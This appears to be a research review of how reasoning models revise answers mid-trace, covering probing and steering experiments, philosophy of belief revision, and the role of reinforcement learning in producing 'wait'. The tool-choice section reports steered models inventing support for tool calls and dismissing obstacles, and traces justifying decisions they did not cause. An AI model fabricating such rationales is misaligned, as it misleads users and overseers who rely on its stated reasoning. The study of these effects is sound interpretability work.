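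These results show that an internal quantity related to confidence can control whether the model writes "wait". They don't show that it normally does, because the intervention may have pushed the activations further than they go on their own. Without any intervention, activations further along the direction correlated with a lower probability of backtracking words in all three models. Those activations also correlated with stopping in Olmo (a rank correlation of 0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not in the distilled model (0.00). Models also sometimes stopped without confidence, writing that they had spent enough time and would go with their current answer.

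### Choosing a tool before reasoning

Some decisions can be predicted before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's decision to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict this decision, using two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The probes' AUC just before the first token of reasoning was above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before and after reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

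A probe could predict the model's choice from features of the prompt, even if the model hadn't yet made a decision. In some When2Call examples, the prompt offers no tools, so a probe only has to detect that the list is empty. The BFCL set combines one collection where the tools don't fit the request with another where they do.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using the average difference in activations before the two kinds of reply. They report that this flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering, the rates were:

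| Model | When2Call, call prevented | When2Call, call induced | BFCL, call prevented | BFCL, call induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect depended on which direction was used. But the researchers steered the model throughout its reasoning and its reply, not only before the trace. On When2Call, the same steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first, but in only 29% when it ran without a trace. If the decision had been complete before the trace, reasoning should not have made it so much easier to flip, so some of the effect probably worked through what the model wrote.

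The traces often justified the new decision. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume function, and it set the volume to 100. Two language models compared the steered and normal responses, knowing which was which. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the flips towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model had invented support for the call or had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

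By contrast, of the 88 flips away from a tool call that the judges agreed on, 61 mainly showed longer hesitation or wavering, and only four showed invented support. The high rate of invented support in flips toward a tool call may therefore come partly from the task. If no tool fits a request, a model can hardly argue for calling one without making something up.

### From tool calls to long mathematical problems

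Deciding whether to call a tool means choosing between two options, and the prompt often makes the choice obvious. But a model usually can't get the answer to a hard mathematics problem without working it out, as Dang and colleagues found when they made a distilled model answer AIME problems immediately. So the model usually could not have settled on a correct answer to such a problem before the trace.

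*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same dependence on the task in five ordinary instruction-tuned models. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted their answers with an AUC of 0.99 or higher on questions about anachronisms and social norms. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. In the one reasoning model tested, probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

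When an answer takes shape during a trace, the timing varies by model and definition. Across the four problem sets that Scalena and colleagues used, the boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through traces from Google's Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% of the way through traces from GPT-OSS-20B. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition for written arithmetic, counting the model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later point. By that standard, the model committed near the end of the trace. It could sometimes give an answer at the start, but that answer was generally not stable.

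The results on tool choice therefore don't carry over to the final answers of long mathematical problems. They might carry over to smaller decisions within the reasoning traces, such as which method to try first or whether to check a result. To test this, a probe could be trained to predict the model's first plan before the model writes it, using problems that can be solved in several ways so that the question alone doesn't reveal the choice.

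## When does a mid-trace change of answer count as a change of mind?

Researchers can show that a model's written answer changed, and sometimes that its activations changed too. That doesn't settle whether the model changed its mind, because the phrase comes from how we describe people. Saying that a person changed their mind usually implies that they held a view, replaced it with another because of some consideration, and kept the new view for at least a while.

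Suppose a woman says the library closes at eight, remembers that it is Saturday, corrects herself to five, and leaves home in time to get there before it closes. She has changed her mind. If "eight" was only a slip of the tongue, she hasn't changed her mind, because she never thought the library closed at eight.

### What changing one's mind takes

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, separates reasoning from proof. A proof shows what follows from what, whereas reasoning is a procedure for changing one's view, by removing beliefs as well as adding them. Suppose a student believes that the base-16 number 66666 has 20 bits and then works out that it has 19. Logic shows that the two answers conflict, but not which one to drop. Harman advises changing a view only for a positive reason, and then changing as little as possible while making the whole more coherent. The student can do this by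 giving up the assumption that the first digit needs all four bits.

Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's later book on the subject, lists more of his principles, including that people shouldn't give up a belief they could immediately and rationally take up again, and that explicit belief is mostly all-or-nothing. In *Change in view* (2008), an extract from the book, Harman describes a belief as a representation that is either in memory or not, though he allows that belief is in some ways a matter of degree. On this account, a drop in confidence from 90% to 60% would not yet be a change of mind.

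The plans in a trace resemble intentions more than beliefs. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, describes a stable intention as one that a person rationally tends not to reconsider, often out of habit rather than deliberation. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it, since a person can reopen a question and reach the same decision. A model that writes "wait", recalculates and gets 20 again has reconsidered its answer without changing it, and most checks of a stated answer end this way.

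Whether someone changed their mind is separate from whether the change was a good one. According to a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the inclinations it was meant to defeat. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* explains that, under this definition, whether a person was weak-willed depends on whether they should have revised the resolution. Someone who gives up a good resolution for a bad reason has still changed their mind. By the same logic, a model's move from a right answer to a wrong one could also count as a change of mind.

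The condition that a consideration must prompt the change is the hardest to pin down. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives an example of inference in which a man remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. For this to be inference, the earlier thoughts must do more than cause the conclusion. Thinking "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause a habitually depressed person to think of the suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first. Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, which says that a person infers a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it for that reason.

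We can compare four positions on what happens in a trace with a shortened, invented example about 66666: "The answer is 20. Wait, the leading digit needs fewer bits. The answer is 19." The doubt is sound, because a leading 6 takes only three bits.

### A change of public commitment

On the least demanding view, people change their minds when they withdraw one public commitment and make another. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) likewise defines a decision as a commitment to a proposition or a plan of action. Stating that the answer is 20 commits the speaker to it, and later stating a different answer replaces that commitment. We can check the withdrawal by reading the rest of the trace, because if a later step still relies on 20, the first commitment still stands.

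This view requires no theory of what happens inside the model, and it easily counts the example as a change of mind. But it would also count the output of a simple program that always printed the same three sentences. It is also unclear whether a trace is public. A student who writes 20 on scrap paper, crosses it out and hands in 19 has committed herself only to 19. Likewise, if users see only the model's final answer, no public commitment has changed.

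### A change of belief

Another position is that the model believed 20 and then came to believe 19. One objection is that a model's beliefs can't change while it writes. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. In their example, a person eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. The smell will still cause nausea after the person learns that the fish was poisoned. Reasons don't weaken this association, but extinction (meeting the smell repeatedly without the sickness) and counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to it) do. Gottlieb and colleagues call a mental transition associative if these methods can change it directly and reasons can't.

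Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a model's behavior. They classify further pretraining as extinction and fine-tuning with human feedback as counterconditioning. Changing the sampling temperature, like putting electrodes in a brain, doesn't target any particular transition. That leaves conversation, which can supply reasons. But the weights stay fixed during a conversation, and they hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. On their argument, a message therefore can't give the model a new belief, and a proposition it doesn't believe can't be the model's own reason for changing an answer. The argument concerns text from a user, but it would also rule out a change of belief between "20" and "19", because the weights are just as fixed while a model writes a trace.

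The argument works best for standing beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep. Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgments as thoughts, and a passing judgment needn't enter long-term memory. Someone adding up a restaurant bill may judge that the subtotal is 47, use it in the next step and never think of it again. The text so far and the activations the model computes from it could play the same role in a trace. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that picking up a rule from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning.

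*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a different idea of belief, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. On this view, the weights don't matter. The model's belief has changed if we can predict what it writes before the doubt by assuming it believes the answer is 20, and what it writes afterwards by assuming it believes the answer is 19. The paper warns that language models' beliefs are less stable and depend far more on context than those of people or animals.

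*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested how well attributing beliefs to language models predicts their behavior. It found that early models were not necessarily coherent enough for talk of beliefs to be useful, but that highly capable ones were. This supports using the word "belief" for current models in general. It doesn't show that one belief replaced another at a particular sentence, which would require predictions from before and after the "wait".

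### A response to reasons

On a more demanding view, the model changed its mind only if it moved to 19 because the leading digit needs fewer bits. The likely alternative is that it moved by association, like Boghossian's depressed man. If a model has learned from many texts that a different answer tends to follow "wait", the word could lead it to 19 whatever reason it gave next.

One could test this by inserting the same doubt after "The answer is 20" for different numbers:

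| Number in base 16 | Leading digit in binary | Correct number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 66666 | 110 | 19 |
| 26666 | 10 | 18 |
| 16666 | 1 | 17 |
| 96666 | 1001 | 20 |

If the model responds to the reason, its answer should drop by one, two and three bits for the first three numbers. For 96666, where the doubt is mistaken, it should keep 20. If it changes to 19 every time, the reason made no difference. Even a perfect score would not show that the model responded to the reason, because it might ignore the inserted doubt and work out each answer afresh. The researchers would have to compare these results with rollouts that continue from "The answer is 20" without the doubt.

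*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared how models update their beliefs with how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would update on the same evidence. Without reasoning, the models diverged substantially from the ideal after only a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, modern models came close to the ideal in 20Q, one of the two test environments, however much evidence they had received. Writing a trace can therefore make the final judgment fit the evidence much better, but this doesn't show whether any particular sentence in the trace was a reason for that judgment.

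Philosophers disagree about how much more is needed to respond to reasons. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit, who argued that robots can't reason if they can't ask themselves how propositions are connected, for example whether two claims are consistent. A sentence like "Wait, is that always so?" has the form of such a question. But Boghossian thinks this requirement is too strict even for people. A child playing hide-and-seek can reason that a friend hiding behind a tree would not have left his bicycle beside it, without having the concept of a proposition.

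Adding a belief that the premises support the conclusion doesn't solve the problem either. In a story by Lewis Carroll that Harman and Boghossian discuss, a tortoise accepts A, B and "if A and B, then Z", but refuses to accept Z. It never draws the conclusion, however many further premises it accepts. Harman replies that a reasoner also needs a disposition to draw it. Some models in the rebus experiments by Guo and colleagues resembled the tortoise. They often wrote that a clue contradicted their answer without effectively revising it.

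Wright (2012) thinks the Taking Condition should be dropped. Smithies agrees in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Boghossian himself later conceded that in quick, effortless cases like the rain example, there seems to be no state of taking. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different requirement, that a theory must explain why it is so odd to draw a conclusion while judging the inference to be bad.

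*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2018) gives the account of inference that is easiest to apply to a machine. On this account, inference is at its core a transition between language-like representations that follows a rule built into the system. The thinker needn't reflect on the rule, but the structure of the representations must drive the transition. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that language models may lack such structure. Researchers would have to study the model's internal computation to settle this, since the trace can look the same either way.

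### A character's change of mind

The last of the four positions, associated with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, is that the "I" in the trace is a character the model portrays. A novelist can write about a detective who changes his mind, suspecting first the butler and then the doctor, without changing her own. Similarly, the trace may portray someone who first thinks the answer is 20. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives this idea some support by noting that language models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

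The comparison works best when the model could have given the right answer all along. If its activations already pointed to 19 when it wrote "The answer is 20", the mistake was the character's, as in the performative reasoning that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions. The comparison works less well when the model has no answer in advance. A novelist who finds out who the murderer is only by writing the book may change her mind along with her detective. If the model, too, arrives at 19 only by writing the trace, the character's reasoning is also the process that produces the model's answer, so the character reading doesn't rule out a change in the model.

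### One draw from a distribution?

Models sample their text, which raises a different doubt. *ChainPrune* (2026) pictures generation as a tree, with the question at the root and a branch for every possible next token. A trace is one path through this tree. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of the paths continuing from "The answer is 20" end in 19. A skeptic could say that a model that switches from 20 to 19 has merely taken one of those paths, and has no more reconsidered than a die that shows a five and then a two.

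*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) fits this picture. It describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, which is roughly a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given the current text. (The paper equates reasoning with "inference", but it means inference from a statistical model under uncertainty, not Boghossian's kind.)

The rule stays fixed, but the probabilities it produces change as the text grows, so we can run rollouts from just before and just after the "wait" sentence. If 19 has a probability of 40% at both points, the sentence made no difference, and a trace that ends in 19 is one of the 40%. If the probability rises from 40% to 95%, something changed at that sentence.

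Chance still plays a part in the second case. The probability before the sentence is an average over everything the model might write next:

P(19 before the sentence) = q · a + (1 − q) · b

Here q is the probability that the model writes the "wait" sentence, a is the probability of 19 if it does, and b is the probability of 19 if it writes something else. With q at 30% and a at 95%, b has to be about 16% for the average to be 40%. Chance determined whether the model wrote the "wait" sentence, but once it had, 19 was almost six times as likely as it would otherwise have been, so the trace contained a real shift even though it was one draw from a distribution.

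The formula also limits how often a firm answer can be reversed. If only 5% of rollouts from "The answer is 20" end in 19, then a sentence that raises this to 95% can occur in at most 5/95 of them, or about 5%. The smaller the initial share of rollouts ending in 19, the rarer such a sentence must be. Every dramatic reversal is therefore unlikely under this test, so low probability doesn't count against calling one a change of mind.

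Rollouts alone can still mislead, so the test needs forced answers as well. In these made-up cases, each cell gives the probability of 19 before and after the "wait" sentence:

| Case | Forced answers | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence makes no difference | 40% → 40% | 40% → 40% |
| The sentence turns the trace | 5% → 90% | 40% → 95% |
| The model nearly always catches its slip | 5% → 90% | 97% → 98% |
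| The model could have answered 19 all along | 90% → 90% | 97% → 98% |

Judging by the rollouts, almost nothing happens in either of the last two cases. But a person who always forgets the leading digit, and always remembers it a moment later, does change their answer for a reason, even though the change is predictable. Only the forced answers distinguish a model that does the same from one that wrote 20 when it could already have answered 19. Forced answers have a weakness too, since a model that must answer right after "The answer is 20" may just repeat the number.

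The test also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so every rollout from a given point is the same. If the trace ends in 19, the probability of 19 is 100% both before and after the sentence, and the test measures no change. At a higher temperature, the test could measure a large shift for a trace with exactly the same words.

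Finally, the test measures whether the sentence had an effect, not whether it worked as a reason, since "Wait, 19 is my lucky number" might raise the probability of 19 just as much.

### People also revise without knowing why

If these conditions are strict, many human changes of mind may fail them too. Resulaj and colleagues asked three people to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and to answer by moving a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved, so the participants saw nothing new after that. In some trials, the hand still set off towards one target and then swerved to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, and they made all three participants more accurate.

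The explanation is that the brain takes 300 to 400 milliseconds to turn what the eye sees into a movement, so the last part of the evidence arrives too late for the first decision. In the researchers' model, noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches a bound on one side, which triggers the decision. The late evidence then keeps adding to the total, and the decision reverses only if the total reaches a second bound before a deadline. For all three participants, the second bound lay on the other side of zero, so if a total of −10 meant "left", late evidence that brought it back to −3 would not change the decision.

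A change of mind in this model also depends partly on chance. The same person, faced with equally difficult dots, changes direction in some trials and not in others. So randomness alone doesn't distinguish reasoning models from people. But the human changes did track the evidence. Resulaj and colleagues found that in trials with a change of mind, the random fluctuations in the dots just before the movement favored the final choice.

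It would be strange to say that the participants took the late dots to support a conclusion, as the Taking Condition requires. One can respond that these swerves aren't changes of mind in the full sense, or that a change of mind doesn't require taking. Resulaj and colleagues lean towards the second view, since they speculate that the same neural mechanism underlies changes of mind about propositions. They admit their model can't explain changes that depend on memory or on a new way of deciding. Revising a mathematical answer after recalling a rule about leading zeros is a change of that kind.

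Later work by van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, extends the explanation to changes in how sure people are. In *Dynamics of neural population responses in prefrontal cortex indicate changes of mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) detected changes of mind in single trials from the activity of groups of neurons, much as researchers use probes to track the answer a model is about to give.

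People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only in a later interview, they noticed at most 26%.

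Most participants explained a choice they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as in the trials without a swap. Some named features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so not every explanation was invented. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this "choice blindness" as a way to continue Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 work on how people report on their own mental processes.

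If a trace states a reason that did not cause the revision, that alone doesn't set the model apart from people. But the experiment doesn't make the stated reason irrelevant. The participants failed to notice that someone had switched the outcome; they hadn't changed their preference for a reason. Their mistakes show that we can't rely on a speaker's explanation to learn whether a consideration changed an answer. For both people and models, we have to vary the consideration and see whether the answer changes too.

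### How long the new view has to last

One might reply that a new view affects what people do later. In Boghossian's example, the man who concludes that the streets are wet chooses his shoes accordingly. A student who realizes that leading zeros don't count will probably remember it next week. A model's trace, however, may be discarded after the answer. A new conversation then starts from the same weights, so the model is as likely to write "The answer is 20" as it was the first time.

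This difference is real but may not be decisive. A man with severe memory loss can change his mind about a chess move even if he forgets the whole game within an hour. The new view only has to last long enough to guide later reasoning or action. In the trace, 19 guides the final answer and any calculations before it. How long a new view must last to count as a change of mind is probably a matter of degree, and a revision that the model reverses in the next sentence lasts very little time.

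A change of mind doesn't require keeping the reasons for it either. Harman points out that people usually forget their original grounds for a belief and may rationally keep the belief anyway. Feldman rejects the view that Harman builds on this, but agrees that he himself no longer knows why he first believed that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. A model is in a similar position if the system deletes its trace but leaves its answer, 19, in the conversation. When a user asks for the reason, the model has to work one out again, and it may give one that had nothing to do with the revision.

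It would be easy to measure whether a change persists beyond the trace. After the model has revised its answer for 66666, one could ask it about 36666, which has 18 bits, with the earlier trace either kept or deleted. If the model then accounts for the leading digit on its first attempt more often than it does in a new conversation, the change has lasted beyond the answer it produced.

### Which findings would support which position

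The four positions make different findings relevant:

| Finding | Position it would support |
|---|---|
| The trace withdraws 20, and no later step relies on it | Public commitment |
| Activations favor 20 before the doubt and 19 after it, and undoing that change brings 20 back | Internal belief |
| The answer follows the reason when the number changes, and a mistaken doubt doesn't alter it | Response to reasons |
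| Activations favor 19 while the trace still argues for 20 | Portrayed character |

Counting how often a trace switches between candidate answers gives evidence only of what the model publicly commits to. Probe results are evidence of what it believes if an intervention supports them. The addition experiment by Kang, Musker and colleagues comes closest to testing the model's reasons, although the model was continuing a calculation, not revising an answer.

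The same trace could satisfy several of these tests. A model might state a new answer, show a matching internal shift and follow the reason it gave, while writing in the voice of a careful student. The positions conflict only if someone claims that one of them is a complete account.

Experiments are unlikely to end the disagreement about belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* notes that a skeptic could accept all of its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. Followers of Dennett would say that the model believed the answer was 19 if this assumption predicts the rest of the trace. Gottlieb and colleagues would reply that the model had acquired no belief because its weights had not changed, and they could say this even of a trace that passed every test in the table.

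## Did reinforcement learning create the habit of revising?

Reasoning models write many revisions, and the best-known explanation is that reinforcement learning taught them to. The claim goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained by reinforcement learning directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one trained only to predict text), without first training it to imitate reasoning traces. The prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, but none to check or reconsider anything. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model nevertheless began to verify its work, reflect on it and try other approaches.

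Discussions of this result often treat three claims as one: that training created revisions, that it made them more frequent, and that it made them more useful. Suppose a base model revises in 1% of its traces and training raises this to 50%, but a revision is no more likely to help than before. Then only the claim about frequency is true.

### Word counts and one equation

DeepSeek-AI tracked accuracy and response length over 10,400 training steps. They also counted how often ten words appeared that three people had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

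The famous "aha moment" is a single example from an intermediate version of the model. The model was asked to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returned to the original equation and squared both sides again. The published excerpt stops before the answer, so it doesn't show whether the revision helped.

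The word counts are hard to interpret because "but" and "check" often don't mark a revision, and longer texts contain more of every word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model with R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after, an eightfold increase. The two studies measured different responses, so we can't simply divide the increase in word counts by the increase in length, but reflective words may hardly have risen as a share of the text.

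The spikes in "wait" look too abrupt to be explained by responses gradually getting longer. However, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and attributes a jump in response length and accuracy at that step to the change. The longer limit may also have contributed to the spikes.

### An algorithm that tolerates long mistakes

Liu and colleagues also suggest a reason why traces might grow without becoming more reflective. In its usual form, GRPO divides the update from each response by the response's length:

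update from response i ∝ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) · Σ over its tokens

Here Aᵢ is the advantage, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens, and the sum adds up the directions that make each token more likely. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 if the response has 1,000 tokens but only −0.00025 if it has 4,000. The algorithm therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong response than in a short one. Among correct responses, it favors short ones.

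To test this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with a version that left out both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both cases as rewards rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after rewards began rising more slowly. The modified version prevented this continued growth and made wrong responses much shorter. It is uncertain how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* contains no division by length. But the experiment shows that growing length alone is poor evidence that a model is learning to revise.

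### Revisions in base models

The strongest evidence against the claim that training created revisions comes from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. Liu and colleagues gave it and five other base models the same 500 questions. They counted a response as reflective only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "recheck" or "think again", and GPT-4o-mini judged it reflective. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives.

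Nearly all the base models reflected on some questions. In one response, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Another published example contains "Aha!", but there the model has only found an identity it can use, which isn't a revision.

The study shows that reflection was present, but not that it was common. A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of eight responses did. If each response had a 5% chance of showing reflection, about 34% of questions would count.

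Other base models show the same behavior. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes reflected on MATH-500 questions, though much less often than a distilled model, and that its activations already differed between reflective and other text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found reflection in OLMo-2-7B after only 198 billion tokens of pretraining, and the ability grew stronger with more pretraining.

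Reinforcement learning can reinforce even a very rare behavior if the model samples it during training. R1-Zero generated 512 rollouts per training step, or about 5.3 million in total. A kind of revision that appeared in one of every 100,000 rollouts would have occurred about 50 times, even if training had never made it more likely. Whenever it appeared in a rollout with a positive advantage, the update would have made it more probable. After a long run, this kind of revision could look new even though the base model could already produce it.

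### Why some models learn to revise

If training amplifies existing behavior, it should work better for models that already check and backtrack. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

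Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low accuracy. After 250 steps of training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did.

Two models from separate families differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed what Llama had learned before reinforcement learning. In some conditions, they trained it to imitate Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular behaviors. In others, they continued its pretraining on mathematical web texts, which another model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers.

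| What Llama learned first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | About 30% |
| Empty traces, or traces of placeholder tokens | About 30–35% |
| Traces with backtracking and the other behaviors | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Similar traces with only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Web texts rich in these behaviors | Comparable to Qwen |
| Web texts with little of them | Limited improvement |

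The traces with wrong solutions are the most informative because Llama could not have learned the right answers from them. It must have gained something from the search process they contain. The result with placeholder tokens rules out the possibility that Llama only needed to write longer responses.

The experiment does not show that backtracking is necessary. Every set of traces that taught a behavior included backtracking, so we don't know whether checking alone would have been enough. Trying one combination after another also works well in Countdown, which makes backtracking unusually useful there. Other habits might matter more on other tasks.

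Gandhi and colleagues also found that when Llama had learned all four behaviors, reinforcement learning increased backtracking and checking but reduced setting subgoals and working backward. Qwen later stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and instead tried combinations until one worked, so a count of reflective phrases would have missed this kind of checking.

### A direction that the base model doesn't act on

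A base model that rarely backtracks might still represent the situations in which a reasoning model would. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for such a representation in Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, its distilled counterpart. They had the distilled model write 300 traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. They then ran both models over these traces and calculated a direction for each:

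v = average activation shortly before backtracking − average activation overall

The most effective directions came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The two models' directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither direction made the base model backtrack when added to its activations.

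Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction represents an abstract concept that the base model already has and that fine-tuning connects to backtracking. The direction did not simply raise the probability of words like "wait". The concept might be doubt about the previous sentence, but they leave its meaning open. The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since it was often active without backtracking and sometimes inactive during backtracking.

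The result partly supports the claim that training created revisions. The representation existed before training, but its connection to the behavior seems to have been new. But the experiment used imitation training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning makes the same connection.

### Learning when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two kinds of training in nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's activations. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning.

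They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added the corresponding direction to the base model. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this closed:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

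The results for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B show the contrast on MATH-500:

| Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| Imitation (R1-Distill) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across all sizes and three problem sets, the hybrids recovered about 11% of the gap for distilled models and about 76% for models trained only by reinforcement learning, where the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, replacing the learned directions with random ones lowered accuracy below the base model's. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation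 also changes the skills themselves.

The hybrid recovered almost nothing for the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied. This fits their finding that the direction alone could not make the base model backtrack.

This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, so the directions were not independent of that model. Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 problems when given only the question, but none with the prompt format used for R1-Zero. If a base model does badly because of its prompt, steering might help simply by getting it to answer properly. Venhoff and colleagues also measured accuracy over whole responses, so their result supports the idea that training teaches timing in general but does not show that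 it improves the timing of revisions.

### Does training make revisions more useful?

R1-Zero's accuracy and its use of reflective words both rose while DeepSeek-AI trained it, but that doesn't show that reflection caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues therefore took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

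This is only weak evidence against the idea that reflection is useful, because R1-Zero may have reflected mainly when an attempt was already going badly. It also doesn't show what training changed, because that would require making the same comparison for the base model.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. It divides the model's behavior into producing a solution and deciding whether to keep or revise it, and argues that reinforcement learning mainly improves the decision. On this account, imitation does not teach genuine self-correction, although training on traces full of reflection can improve first answers. That matches what Kang, Deng and colleagues found when they trained models on such traces.

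Their results for reinforcement learning fit the hypothesis less well, because almost all of the gain came from better first answers. If training had mainly improved the decision to revise, later corrections would probably have contributed more. The hypothesis could still be right about revisions made before the first candidate answer.

A model could also learn to revise more selectively. *OPD-Aha* (2026) tracked this in models that work with images and text. Early in training, reflection words became more likely at every position. Later, the increase faded at most positions but remained strong just before a reflection. These models learned by distillation, though, so reinforcement learning may not follow the same pattern.

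### Has work from 2026 changed the picture?

Several studies support the view that reinforcement learning amplifies habits a model already has. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces "wait" through earlier stages of training and through reinforcement learning from base models with and without the habit. It treats a widely cited example of "wait a moment" emerging during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current reinforcement learning methods mostly strengthen reasoning patterns set in the earliest stages of training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

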